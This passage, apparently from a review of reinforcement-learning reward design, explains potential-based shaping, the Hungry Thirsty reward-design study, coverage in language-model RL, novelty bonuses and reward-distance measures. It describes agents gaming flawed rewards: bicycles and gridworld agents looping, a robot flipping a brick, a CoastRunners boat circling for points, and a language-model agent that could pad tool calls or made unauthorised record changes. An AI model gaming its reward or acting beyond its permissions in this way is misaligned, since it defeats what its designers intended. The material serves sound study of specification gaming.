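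The bonus also isn't potential-based, so adding it can change which policy is best. An agent would earn slightly more from eleven unnecessary but successful lookups than from completing the task. In a group where every attempt fails, the bonus alone determines which attempts are reinforced, whether or not their tool calls were useful. The agent showed little sign of padding its work in this way, since after training it took fewer turns and made fewer unauthorised changes to records. The same bonus could still cause problems with longer training or more freely available tools.

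### What the starting model already covers

Researchers use the word coverage for how much probability a model gives to good answers before reinforcement learning starts. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure it by comparing the model, π̂, with a source of good answers, π:

Cov_N = probability that π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N,

where x is a question and y is an answer drawn from π. This is the share of good answers that the model gives at least N times less often than the source does, so a lower number is better. If the source gives a certain answer half the time and the model gives it once in 1,000 attempts, the ratio is 500. That answer counts against the model at N = 100 but not at N = 1,000.

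Chen and colleagues prove that picking the best of about N attempts works well if and only if the model has good coverage. For GRPO, they say only that researchers believe some form of coverage is necessary. They also found that coverage can get worse while a model's average fit to its training text keeps improving. Developers therefore can't rely on average fit, the usual measure of pretraining progress, to predict whether reinforcement learning will get started.

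Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* by training models to produce a particular film quotation. Apart from a length penalty, the reward depended only on success.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
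| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The largest model failed completely, although it was capable of learning the quotation. After training on examples that included the quotation, the same model started at 42.8 per cent and reached 100.

A low starting success rate matters less when the reward includes credit for partial progress. On one competition maths problem, training with a success-only reward raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's success rate from 3.9 to 10.2 per cent, while adding credit for five intermediate results raised it to 92.2 per cent. But Clay and colleagues designed those five rewards for this problem, using its known solution, and few training sets include such detail. When they first trained the model away from the correct answer until its success rate was zero, even the detailed reward didn't restore the answer, although the model earned more partial credit.

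These results bear on a dispute about whether reinforcement learning can teach a language model anything new. *Primitives and Paths* describes one view, that it mostly makes a model's existing good answers more common. This view is supported by the finding that trained models do better than the original models with a few attempts per question, but the originals often catch up when allowed many. Clay and colleagues argue that the limit comes from sparse rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The star-graph experiment suggests that even a sparse reward can overcome this limit, because learning to solve medium graphs changed what the model could produce on large ones.

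Most of these obstacles disappear when a model already succeeds sometimes, so success-only rewards work well for such models. At a success rate of 20 per cent, 83 per cent of groups of eight are useful, and each improvement produces more correct answers to learn from until groups with only correct answers become common. The reward also leaves the model free to find a good method. Ran-Milo and colleagues examined 100 correct solutions by their trained model to problems with a single chain of dependencies. In 98 of them, the model traced the chain back from the unknown and then calculated forward, an efficient method that the reward did not specify.

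Clay and colleagues also tried giving models partial credit for how closely their output matched the film quotation, letter by letter. This raised Qwen3-1.7B from about 0.5 to nearly 50 per cent exact matches. But when the model had already learned the quotation before this training, it produced fewer exact matches with this reward than with the success-only one, probably because a near miss earned almost as much reward as an exact match.

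## Gridworld experts who replaced a reward that worked

In most of the cases so far, some agent learned nothing from the sparse reward, so designers had good reason to change something. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied a task where every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward. Almost all the experts they observed replaced it anyway, and about half of the replacements described a different task.

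### Hungry Thirsty

The task, Hungry Thirsty, comes from the 2009 paper by Singh and colleagues that also introduced the boxes experiment. Food sits in one corner of a grid and water in another, with walls between some squares. At each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. Eating works only at the food and only if the agent isn't thirsty, and it keeps the agent fed for one step. Drinking works only at the water and ends the agent's thirst, which then has a 10 per cent chance of returning at each step.

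In Booth and colleagues' version, an episode lasts 200 steps and the task metric counts the steps on which the agent is fed. A good agent eats until it gets thirsty, walks to the water, drinks and walks back.

The reward depends only on hunger and thirst, so four numbers define it:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, fed but thirsty, fed and not thirsty]

The task metric itself is [0, 0, 1, 1]. An untrained agent rarely eats, so for that agent this is a sparse reward.

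Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards on a Q-learning agent that lived for 75,000 steps. The best was [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5]. Its entries work as follows:

- A hungry, thirsty agent loses 0.05 per step.
- A hungry agent that isn't thirsty loses only 0.01, so drinking improves its reward by 0.04 per step. The entry is still negative, so an agent that stays at the water keeps losing.
- An agent gets 1.0 if thirst returns on the same step as it eats. This is more than it gets for eating without becoming thirsty, which looks odd, but the agent can't exploit it. It has no control over when thirst returns, and it can't eat again until it has drunk.
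- A fed agent that isn't thirsty gets 0.5.

Performance depended heavily on the size of the gap between the first two entries. Every reward that beat the best one that ignored thirst had a positive gap, and performance peaked at a gap of 0.04. Some rewards made not being thirsty so valuable that agents drank too much and ate too little.

A reward for food alone did very poorly in this experiment. Singh and colleagues suggest this was because it had no negative values. Their agent's value estimates started near zero, so a small penalty for hunger would have encouraged it to try new actions. Booth and colleagues' agents had more time, with up to 5,000 episodes, or a million steps, in one layout.

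### Thirty experts with an hour each

Booth and colleagues first surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward in the past year. Twenty-two had refined their latest reward by trial and error. Thirteen had changed it because the agent stopped improving at an unsatisfactory level, and seven because the agent had found a loophole.

They then watched 30 people design a reward for Hungry Thirsty. Each participant spent 55 minutes choosing the four numbers, an algorithm and its settings, and training agents with them, then submitted the best combination. The algorithms were PPO, A2C (another policy-gradient method) and DDQN (a deep Q-network). The participants knew the goal was to eat as much as possible, and a graph showed them how often each agent ate. The ten whose agents ate most would receive a $10 bonus.

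Twenty-nine of the 30 experts shaped their reward. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and only two kept their first.

Booth and colleagues used value iteration, the planning method that solved the corridor, to check which behaviour each submitted reward favoured. They computed a near-optimal policy for each reward and compared how much the agent ate under it with how much it ate under the policy for [0, 0, 1, 1]. Value iteration works directly from the environment's rules, so a failure on this test means that the reward favours the wrong behaviour, not that an agent had trouble learning.

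When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed, but only 14 passed when the food and water were as far apart as possible. So 16 participants (53 per cent) had submitted a reward that failed to encode the task in at least some layouts, although they had been asked for one that worked in all of them. The test used the discount factor each participant had chosen, which may have caused some of the failures.

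The participants were less experienced than the word "expert" suggests. Seventeen were PhD students, five were master's students, seven were advanced undergraduates and one was a postdoctoral researcher. They could qualify by passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth. The first 12 also had a harder task, on a six-by-six grid, before Booth and colleagues reduced it to four by four. Even in the smaller grid, 8 of 18 rewards failed in the hardest layout.

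### Why one agent should never leave the water

Participant P25 submitted the reward [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. Booth and colleagues found that the best policy for this reward is to keep drinking forever, even though the values look sensible. Being fed and not thirsty gets the most, and being hungry and thirsty gets the least.

The reason is easiest to see when the food and water are nine steps apart, the longest distance in the four-by-four grid. Suppose an agent is never thirsty on a step when it drinks. If it stays at the water and drinks on every step, it is always hungry but never thirsty, so it earns 0.3 per step.

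Now suppose it goes to eat instead, and is lucky enough not to get thirsty on the way:

| Stage | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Drink | 1 | 0.30 |
| Walk to the food | 9 | 9 × 0.3 = 2.70 |
| Eat until thirsty | 10 on average | 9 × 1.0 − 0.35 = 8.65 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | 9 × (−1.0) = −9.00 |
| Whole cycle | 29 | 2.65 |

The cycle earns 2.65 over 29 steps, or about 0.09 per step. An agent that stayed at the water would have earned 8.70 in the same 29 steps, so the agent loses more reward by walking back than it gains from the meal.

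Most trips go worse than this. The chance of walking nine steps without getting thirsty is 0.9⁹, or 39 per cent. An agent that gets thirsty on the way can't eat when it arrives, so its best option is to turn round at once, losing a point on every step back. Averaged over successful and failed trips, the cycle earns −0.08 per step. Over 200 steps, that comes to about −17. An agent that stays at the water earns 60 over the same period, even though it never eats and the travelling agent eats about 45 times.

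These figures ignore discounting and the start and end of the episode. They also assume that thirst cannot return on the same step as a drink. If it could, staying at the water would earn 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.17 per step, which is still more than the lucky cycle earns.

The same calculation works for other rewards and distances:

| Reward | Staying at the water | Cycle, 3 steps apart | Cycle, 9 steps apart |
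|---|---|---|---|
| Task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Singh and colleagues' best, [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5] | −0.01 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| P23, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0] | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| P25, [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0] | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.08 |

P23's reward favours eating when the food is close and drinking when the food is far away, which agrees with Booth and colleagues' test. A designer who watched an agent in an easy layout would see it eat and drink as intended. Participants trained each agent in a new random layout, but with 12 possible layouts and only a few attempts, they could easily miss the hardest ones.

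Removing the positive reward for drinking wouldn't have fixed P25's reward. If that reward were 0 instead of 0.3, staying at the water would earn nothing, but the cycle would earn −0.20 per step because of the heavy penalty for walking back thirsty. Another participant, P5, noticed this problem while designing a reward and realised the penalty for being hungry and thirsty was too high.

### Rating states instead of adding up rewards

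Participants spoke aloud as they worked, and Booth and colleagues sorted their comments into themes. Most participants (83 per cent) had rated how good each state was. One of them, P25, gave the best state 1 and the worst −1, then placed the other two in between, reasoning that avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger.

Giving an agent 0.3 for being hungry and not thirsty is reasonable as a judgement about a single moment, because that agent is closer to its next meal than a thirsty one. But a learning algorithm maximises the sum of rewards, and the agent can stay hungry and not thirsty indefinitely, collecting 0.3 at every step. Only 30 per cent of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate or that the number of visits to a state matters. Booth and colleagues consider this oversight the main cause of the faulty rewards.

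The mistake confuses reward with value. Having drunk is useful because it makes later meals possible, and a learner's value estimates can capture that without any reward for drinking. P25's reward paid for this usefulness again on every step, whether or not a meal followed. (Potential-based shaping avoids the problem by paying only for changes of state.)

Participants didn't always avoid the problem even when they understood it. P23 pointed out that an agent with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would stay at the water instead of looking for food, but P23's own reward gave 0.5 for that state. The format may have encouraged participants to rate states by asking for a separate number for each one.

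### Rewards that suit only one learner

A reward can describe the task correctly but work well with only one algorithm or set of settings. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but does badly on new data.

To find out how common this is, they trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards, ten agents for each, and ranked the rewards by how much the agents ate during training. Then they changed one setting, ranked the rewards again, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 if both rankings put every pair of rewards in the same order, −1 if every pair is reversed, and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

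The correlations were 0.04, 0.07 and 0.12 between discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5, and 0.11 between learning rates of 0.05 and 0.25. Even the highest correlation, 0.12, means that two rankings agree on only about 56 per cent of pairs, barely more than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is best under a given reward, so those three comparisons don't isolate the effect of the learner. The learning rate only affects how the agent learns, so the 0.11 is better evidence of that effect. Random variation between training runs would lower all of these figures somewhat.

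The rankings were unstable, but the best reward at the usual settings held up fairly well. It was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which is the task metric multiplied by 0.55 with 0.05 subtracted at every step. Since every episode has 200 steps, this change doesn't affect how the reward ranks policies, so the reward is still faithful. It also has the small penalty for hunger that Singh and colleagues' food-only reward lacked. Booth and colleagues retrained the leading rewards 1,000 times each, and the midpoints of their estimated ranges give these averages:

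| Discount factor and learning rate | Winner of the first search at those settings | Fed steps per episode with that reward | Fed steps per episode with [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.05 | [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 49 | 49 |
| 0.8 and 0.05 | [−0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.5] | 44 | 54 |
| 0.5 and 0.05 | [−1, −1, 0, 1] | 49 | 50 |
| 0.99 and 0.25 | [−0.1, −0.1, 1.0, 0.05] | 38 | 27 |

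The rescaled task metric matched or beat the original winner at all three discount factors but did clearly worse at the higher learning rate. A reward that states the task correctly can therefore still do worse than another reward when the learner changes.

Training the other algorithms takes much longer, so Booth and colleagues compared them on only 107 rewards. Participants had written all of these during their sessions, and all encoded the task at least in easy layouts. Reward rankings under PPO and A2C had a correlation of 0.25, while correlations for the other five pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.13. Agents trained on the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0] were fed for about 28 steps per episode under DDQN and about 3 under A2C.

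Of the 107 rewards, the plain task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], performed best with both PPO and A2C. Participants who chose either algorithm could have done better by using that metric unchanged. Other rewards performed best with DDQN and Q-learning.

Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting. They took the 22 people who had tried more than one reward and whose final choice was valid in the easiest layout, then retrained agents on all of those people's rewards with standard versions of the three algorithms. They counted a final reward as overfitted if, with at least one algorithm, a reward the same person had rejected produced 20,000 more fed steps over 5,000 episodes, or four more per episode. Fifteen of the 22 people (68 per cent) had submitted an overfitted reward. P20, for example, rejected a reward that kept DDQN agents fed for about 28 steps per episode and submitted one that kept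 them fed for 0.2.

This definition is broad, because a final reward fails if it loses to just one alternative with just one algorithm. When Booth and colleagues averaged over the three algorithms instead, 11 of 24 participants (46 per cent) had overfitted. Neither test used the participants' own algorithms and settings, so some of the final rewards may have been poor choices for any learner, including the participant's own.

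The study covers only one small task with a known metric, but designers have run into the same problem with robots. *FastTD3* (2025) describes training a simulated humanoid to walk with a reward that developers had tuned for PPO. With the FastTD3 algorithm, the same reward produced abrupt arm movements that made the gait unsuitable for a real robot. The researchers strengthened the reward's penalties to suit FastTD3. When they trained with PPO on the retuned reward, the robot learned slowly and walked too slowly.

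Overfitting also makes algorithms harder to compare. If researchers tune a reward for their own method and then test a rival on it, the rival may lose only because of the reward. Testing a component of the method by removing it can mislead in the same way. Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one that states the task and scores the agent, and another that designers can tune for each learner as a training setting.

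### Checking a reward before training

Trial and error requires a full training run for each new reward. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, tested a check that takes less computation. Someone who knows the task ranks a few rollouts from best to worst, and a program compares that ranking with the order of the rollouts' returns under the proposed reward. The score is again based on Kendall's tau.

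The researchers showed 11 practitioners pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty and asked them to choose the better one in each pair. Most of the rewards came from Booth and colleagues' participants. The practitioners picked the reward that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time without the score, 93 per cent with it, and 95 per cent when they also saw a chart of the two rankings. The expert's ranking of 12 rollouts came directly from the task metric, so it was more reliable than a person's judgement might be.

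The score measures agreement with the expert, not how easily an agent can learn from the reward. If the expert cared only about success, the success-only reward for the 20-step corridor would get a perfect score, even though a random agent would almost never earn that reward.

In a later experiment, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to design a reward instead of choosing between two. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, they describe how the practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. Agents trained on these rewards landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts if the designer had seen the score, and in 20 per cent if not. Both averages are very uncertain because each group had only five or six people. Designers who saw the score did only slightly less work, adjusting their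 weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those who didn't.

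## A bicycle rewarded for progress: when added reward changes the task

In Hungry Thirsty, participant P25 wrote a reward under which an agent did best by never leaving the water. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) met a similar problem 25 years earlier in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their agent had to learn to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal, and they added a reward for progress to help it. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account of the first experiments, in which they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

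Suppose the agent earns a point for every metre it gets closer to a goal 1,000 metres away. Riding straight there earns 1,000 points. A lap of a circle with a 30-metre radius takes the agent 60 metres closer and then 60 metres further away, which earns 60 points because moving away isn't penalised. After 17 laps it has 1,020 points, and it can keep going. Without discounting, a bonus for arriving only increases the number of laps the agent needs to earn more than it would by riding to the goal.

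### Paying for the change in a score

Klassen gives a smaller example, a row of four positions with a goal after the last one. Each move along the row gives a reward of −1, and the move into the goal gives 100. The direct route from the first position totals −3 + 100 = 97.

To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for every move to the right. A move right now earns 2 points and a move left still loses 1, so stepping right and back again earns 1 point. An agent that steps back and forth 107 times earns 107 points without reaching the goal, which is more than the 106 it would earn by taking the direct route.

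The repair comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds only

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

when the agent moves from s to s′. In the row, let the potentials be −9, −6, −3 and 0, with 0 for the goal, and leave out discounting. A move right still earns an extra 3 points, but a move left now costs an extra 3.

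| Behaviour | Original reward | 3 points for moving right | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Ten loops, then to the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |
| Each loop | −2 | +1 | −2 |

The agent now loses 2 points by going around the loop, as it did under the original reward. Both routes to the goal earn 9 points more than they did under that reward, so they still differ by 20 points.

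This works for any potential, because almost everything cancels when the added rewards are summed. Over an attempt that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). The same happens at every later state until the last, which leaves

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

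If the potential is 0 where the attempt ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains of the added reward. The policy doesn't choose the starting state, so it can't influence this amount. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same number, which preserves the whole ranking of policies as well as which one is best. If the original reward stated the task correctly, the combined reward does too.

With discounting, a loop of L steps that starts and ends at s earns a shaping reward of (γ^L − 1)Φ(s), which is not quite zero. At γ = 0.99, a two-step loop starting at the first position earns about 0.18. But the loop also delays the later shaping rewards, which reduces their discounted value by the same 0.18.

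### What the theorem does and doesn't rule out

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward changes the best policy in some environments, though not necessarily in all. A designer who can assume more about the environment may still be able to use such a reward safely. In Klassen's row, a bonus of 0.5 for moving right is not potential-based, but each loop still loses 1.5 points, so the direct route remains best. Any bonus below 2 is safe there. If moves carried no penalty, even a bonus of 0.5 would make looping worthwhile.

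Giving a bonus only once prevents loops but not other distortions. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies rewards written by language models, points out that a one-time milestone bonus can still change which rollouts rank higher. If a milestone worth 5 points lay two moves off the direct route, an agent that took the detour would lose 4 points and gain 5, so it would score higher than one that went straight to the goal.

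The undiscounted version of the theorem assumes that every policy eventually reaches a final state, so it formally excludes an agent that circles forever. The terms still cancel in that case, since each closed loop adds Φ(s) − Φ(s) = 0.

### Why the potential must be zero at the end

The term γ^T Φ(s_T) can change which outcome is best for the agent if attempts can end in different states. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states, one worth 0 and the other 100. If their potentials are 1,000 and 10, and the agent starts from a state with potential 0, it earns 1,000γ for reaching the first and 100 + 10γ for reaching the second. The agent therefore earns more by reaching the state worth 0 whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting both potentials to 0 removes the problem.

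Grześ applies the rule to any state where an attempt ends, even if a time limit ended it. If the limit exists only for training and the learner still counts the estimated value of the last state, that state can keep its potential.

Rewards for self-driving cars show why the rule matters. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox compares a car that makes progress for four steps and then crashes with one that stays parked. With 1 point per step of progress and −1 for a collision, the car that crashes earns 3 and the parked car 0. Knox and colleagues tested nine published driving rewards, and seven gave a higher score to a drive that crashes halfway than to staying parked. If the progress reward were potential-based, with a potential of 0 at the end, the crash would also cancel the 4 points of progress, leaving a total of −1, below the parked car.

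Few designers take this precaution. In the same review, 13 of 19 papers on driving used reward shaping. The reviewers examined eight of these closely, and none used a recognised safe method or discussed whether its shaping was safe.

### Choosing a useful potential

The proof holds even for a useless potential. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow, because the theorem covers which policies are best, not how quickly a learner finds them.

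The ideal potential is the optimal value function V*, which gives the expected return from each state under the best policy. An action then earns

r + γV*(s′) − V*(s),

which averages 0 for a best action and less than 0 for any other. The agent no longer has to look ahead, because each action's consequences show up in its immediate reward. But calculating V* normally means solving the task. Someone who knew both V* and the effects of each action could choose the best action directly, without training anything.

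Designers therefore approximate it. In one of Ng and colleagues' experiments, as Klassen describes it, an agent crossed a grid where each move went in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Each step carried a penalty of 1, so they estimated the remaining penalty as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In a harder version, where the agent had to collect four numbered flags on the way, the potential depended on how many it had already collected. More recently, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) used a model that processes images and text to supply the potential, which can improve during training without losing the guarantee.

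For some learners, shaping is just another way to set the starting estimates. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two Q-learning agents. One receives shaping rewards. The other doesn't, but each of its starting estimates is higher by Φ(s). The second agent's error when it updates an estimate is

r + γ[Φ(s′) + max Q(s′, ·)] − [Φ(s) + Q(s, a)],

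where Q stands for the first agent's estimates. Rearranged, this is the first agent's error with the shaping reward included. Given the same experience, both agents make the same updates, and their estimates always differ by exactly Φ(s). That difference is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect which action looks best.

In the 20-step corridor, suppose the potential is 1 at every step and 0 once the attempt ends. A wrong action then earns −1 and a correct one 0. By Wiewiora's result, this is equivalent to starting all the estimates at 1, which got the Q-learning agent through the corridor by its 61st attempt instead of after about a trillion. This potential is also V*, the ideal potential. It is unusually easy to find here because writing it down requires knowing only that success remains possible until the attempt ends, not which actions are correct.

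Changing the potential from 1 to −1 has the opposite effect. A wrong action now earns 1 because it ends the attempt and raises the potential to 0. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate will almost certainly settle on an early mistake and repeat it forever. The ranking of policies doesn't change, because a complete success earns 2 and any failure earns 1.

Other learners gain nothing from either potential. When GRPO scores whole attempts, all attempts in a group start from the same state, so potential-based shaping adds the same −Φ(s₀) to every total, and subtracting the group average removes it. Shaping therefore can't provide a learning signal when every attempt in a group fails, whereas SpeechGym's bonus could because it was not potential-based. To use potentials, an algorithm has to assign credit within an attempt. *PGPO* (2026), a method for agents that act over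 many turns, does this by estimating potentials from groups of attempts and turning the one-step differences into credit.

### The same best policy, but different learning

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested several added rewards on the same learner, a PPO agent. The agent had to cross a nine-by-nine grid divided by a line of lava or wall with a single gap. It could see only the nearby squares, in a seven-by-seven or five-by-five view. Reaching the goal earned up to 1 point, with less for slower arrivals, and stepping into lava ended the attempt with no reward.

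One potential was based on the straight-line distance to the goal, and another on the shortest route around obstacles. A third reward had the same flaw as the bicycle reward, because it gave a bonus for each reduction in straight-line distance but no penalty for increases. The table shows the success rate after training, averaged over ten runs for each reward.

| Added reward | Lava, 7×7 view | Lava, 5×5 view | Wall, 7×7 view | Wall, 5×5 view |
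|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 71% | 100% | 96% |
| Straight-line potential | 61% | 71% | 97% | 93% |
| Shortest-route potential | 93% | 89% | 98% | 68% |
| Payment for approaching only | 0% | – | 0% | – |

All 20 runs with the bicycle-style bonus failed, and the trained agents went in loops. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including turns, and earns about 0.12. Repeated indefinitely with γ = 0.99, the loop is worth about 2 points, roughly as much as reaching the goal. The straight-line potential uses the same distances but gives agents no incentive to loop, and most agents trained with it learned the task.

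The shortest-route potential clearly helped with lava. Without shaping, the agents mainly struggled to find the gap. This potential led them through it, while straight-line distance could lead them up to the lava beside it. But calculating the shortest route requires a map, which the agents never saw, so the designer was giving them the solution through the reward.

Agents also died more often early in training with shaping. Both potentials are negative before the end and 0 at the end, so stepping into lava earns a positive shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, under the straight-line potential, a step into lava earns about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns 0.12. Dying and arriving bring the same total shaping reward over the whole attempt, and only arriving earns the task reward, but a new agent hasn't learned that yet. With the larger view, 53 per cent of attempts in the first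 500,000 steps ended in lava under the straight-line potential, compared with 23 per cent without shaping.

The figure for the wall task is low because three runs with the shortest-route potential never learned and looped until time ran out. No unshaped run failed this way, though with ten runs each the difference could be chance. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected a side effect of discounting, which rewards the agent slightly at every step, even for standing still, and more the further it is from the goal. They added a constant to the potential so that the agent lost reward for standing still, but two of ten runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

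### Correcting a novelty bonus

The novelty bonuses used on Montezuma's Revenge are not potential-based, and they can change which policy is best. RND agents, for example, take unnecessary risks around the skulls because danger produces unfamiliar screens. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ways to keep the bonus without changing the best policy.

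One earlier method gives the bonus during play and subtracts all of it at the last step. For the two to cancel after discounting, the final penalty must equal the discounted bonus divided by γ raised to the length of the attempt. With γ = 0.99 and 2,000 steps, a discounted bonus of 1 requires a penalty of about 500 million. Agents trained this way never scored a point. Subtracting the bonus after one step avoided such large penalties, but agents still did significantly worse than those with plain RND. A third method fades the bonus out by the halfway point of training. Its agents started well, but their scores collapsed as the bonus disappeared.

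ADOPS, the method Forbes and colleagues propose, changes the bonus only when it would alter whether an action looks worse than the policy's average on game score. The learner estimates the score and the bonus separately. If an action looks worse than average on score alone, but the bonus would make it look as good or better, ADOPS reduces the bonus just enough to prevent that. If an action looks at least as good as average on score, but the bonus would make it look worse, ADOPS raises the bonus. Unlike in potential-based shaping, the total added reward can still depend on what the agent does.

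The best version phased in these corrections during training, because the estimates are poor at first. Over 20 runs, it scored significantly higher than plain RND (p = 0.038). The proof that ADOPS preserves the best policies assumes that the value estimates are accurate and that the learner doesn't settle on a policy that changing one action would improve. Neither assumption is certain to hold in a game this large.

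### Rewards at distance zero

Researchers have also used the cancelling property to measure how much two rewards differ. Gleave and colleagues introduced the best-known measure, EPIC, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It first converts each reward R to a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here A is a random action, and S and S′ are random states from the same distribution. Substituting γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for R makes the terms cancel, so C is 0. Shaping therefore leaves the standard form unchanged. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms and gives the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 for identical forms to 1 for opposite ones.

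EPIC gives a distance of 0 between a reward and its shaped version, which is appropriate for comparing goals because the two rank policies identically. But this means the distance is also 0 between the corridor's success-only reward and each of its two shaped versions, even though one trains the Q-learning agent quickly and the other almost certainly never does.

The 2020 paper reports that a learned reward's distance from the true one predicts how well policies trained on it will perform. That result concerns rewards that misstate the task to different degrees. The distance is 0 for every reward that states the task correctly, so it can't predict which of those will train an agent.

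*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC evaluates learned rewards in situations outside their training data, where their values are unreliable. *STARC* (2023) proves that a small distance on any measure of EPIC's type doesn't guarantee a proportionately small loss from optimising the wrong reward. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) still treats it as crucial that shaped and unshaped rewards count as equivalent.

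## Block stacking and step-by-step grading: partial credit that agents exploited

One of the best-known cases of an agent exploiting partial credit comes from the brick-stacking project mentioned earlier, whose reward formula had five terms. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm had six joints and three fingers, and each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds.

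### A brick turned upside down

The success-only reward was 1 for each step on which the bricks were stacked and 0 otherwise. The return therefore measures how long the stack stands, so the reward states the task correctly if the designer wants the arm to build the stack quickly and leave it alone.

With a reward like this, agents could learn either half of the task, lifting a brick off the table or stacking a brick that started in the gripper. They made no progress on the full task because an untrained arm almost never does both in one attempt.

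Popov and colleagues therefore added partial credit. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes one version that failed, in which the reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face when the arm wasn't touching the brick. That face is one brick's height above the table when the brick is stacked on another of the same size, but also when the brick lies upside down on the table. Both positions earned the same reward, and turning a brick over is much easier than stacking it, so the agent flipped the brick.

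Popov and colleagues put the flip down to a grasping reward that used the wrong reference point on the brick. They don't say exactly how they corrected it, but their published reward leaves no credit for flipping:

| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Fingers away from the brick | 0 to 0.125, rising as they approach |
| Fingers at the brick | 0.125 |
| Brick more than 3 cm above the table | 0.25 to 0.5, rising as it nears the stacking position |
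| Bricks stacked | 1 |

The brick can get 3 cm above the table only if the arm is holding it. The stacking test uses a point near the brick's centre, which stays at about the same height when the brick turns over. The arm learned the whole task with this reward, but when it got credit for reaching and grasping without any distance-based terms, it learned to grasp but not to stack.

While designing the reward, the researchers also found that some agents held the brick but didn't stack it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. Suppose 60 steps remain and an arm earns 0.5 per step for holding the brick beside the stack, or 30 points. Placing the brick takes 10 steps without reward, then earns 1 per step for the remaining 50 steps, or 50 points, if it works and nothing if it fails. Trying to stack therefore earns more on average only if it succeeds more than 60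 per cent of the time. An arm that is still learning would succeed less often than that, so it would earn more by keeping hold of the brick.

Popov and colleagues also trained agents with the success-only reward alone by starting attempts at random points along the path of a controller that could already do the task, much as OpenAI later did with Montezuma's Revenge. Every agent learned to stack within a million steps, whereas agents that started from the beginning with the full partial-credit reward needed up to ten million. But this method requires a controller or human demonstrator that can already stack bricks.

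The boat-racing game CoastRunners has a similar flaw, because it gives points for hitting targets along the course instead of for progress round it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and didn't finish the course, yet it scored 20 per cent more than human players on average. Krakovna and colleagues call the points a shaping reward that changed the best policy. But the points were part of the game, like those in Montezuma's Revenge, and OpenAI had assumed that a high score would reflect finishing the race.

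### Bonuses for the form of an answer

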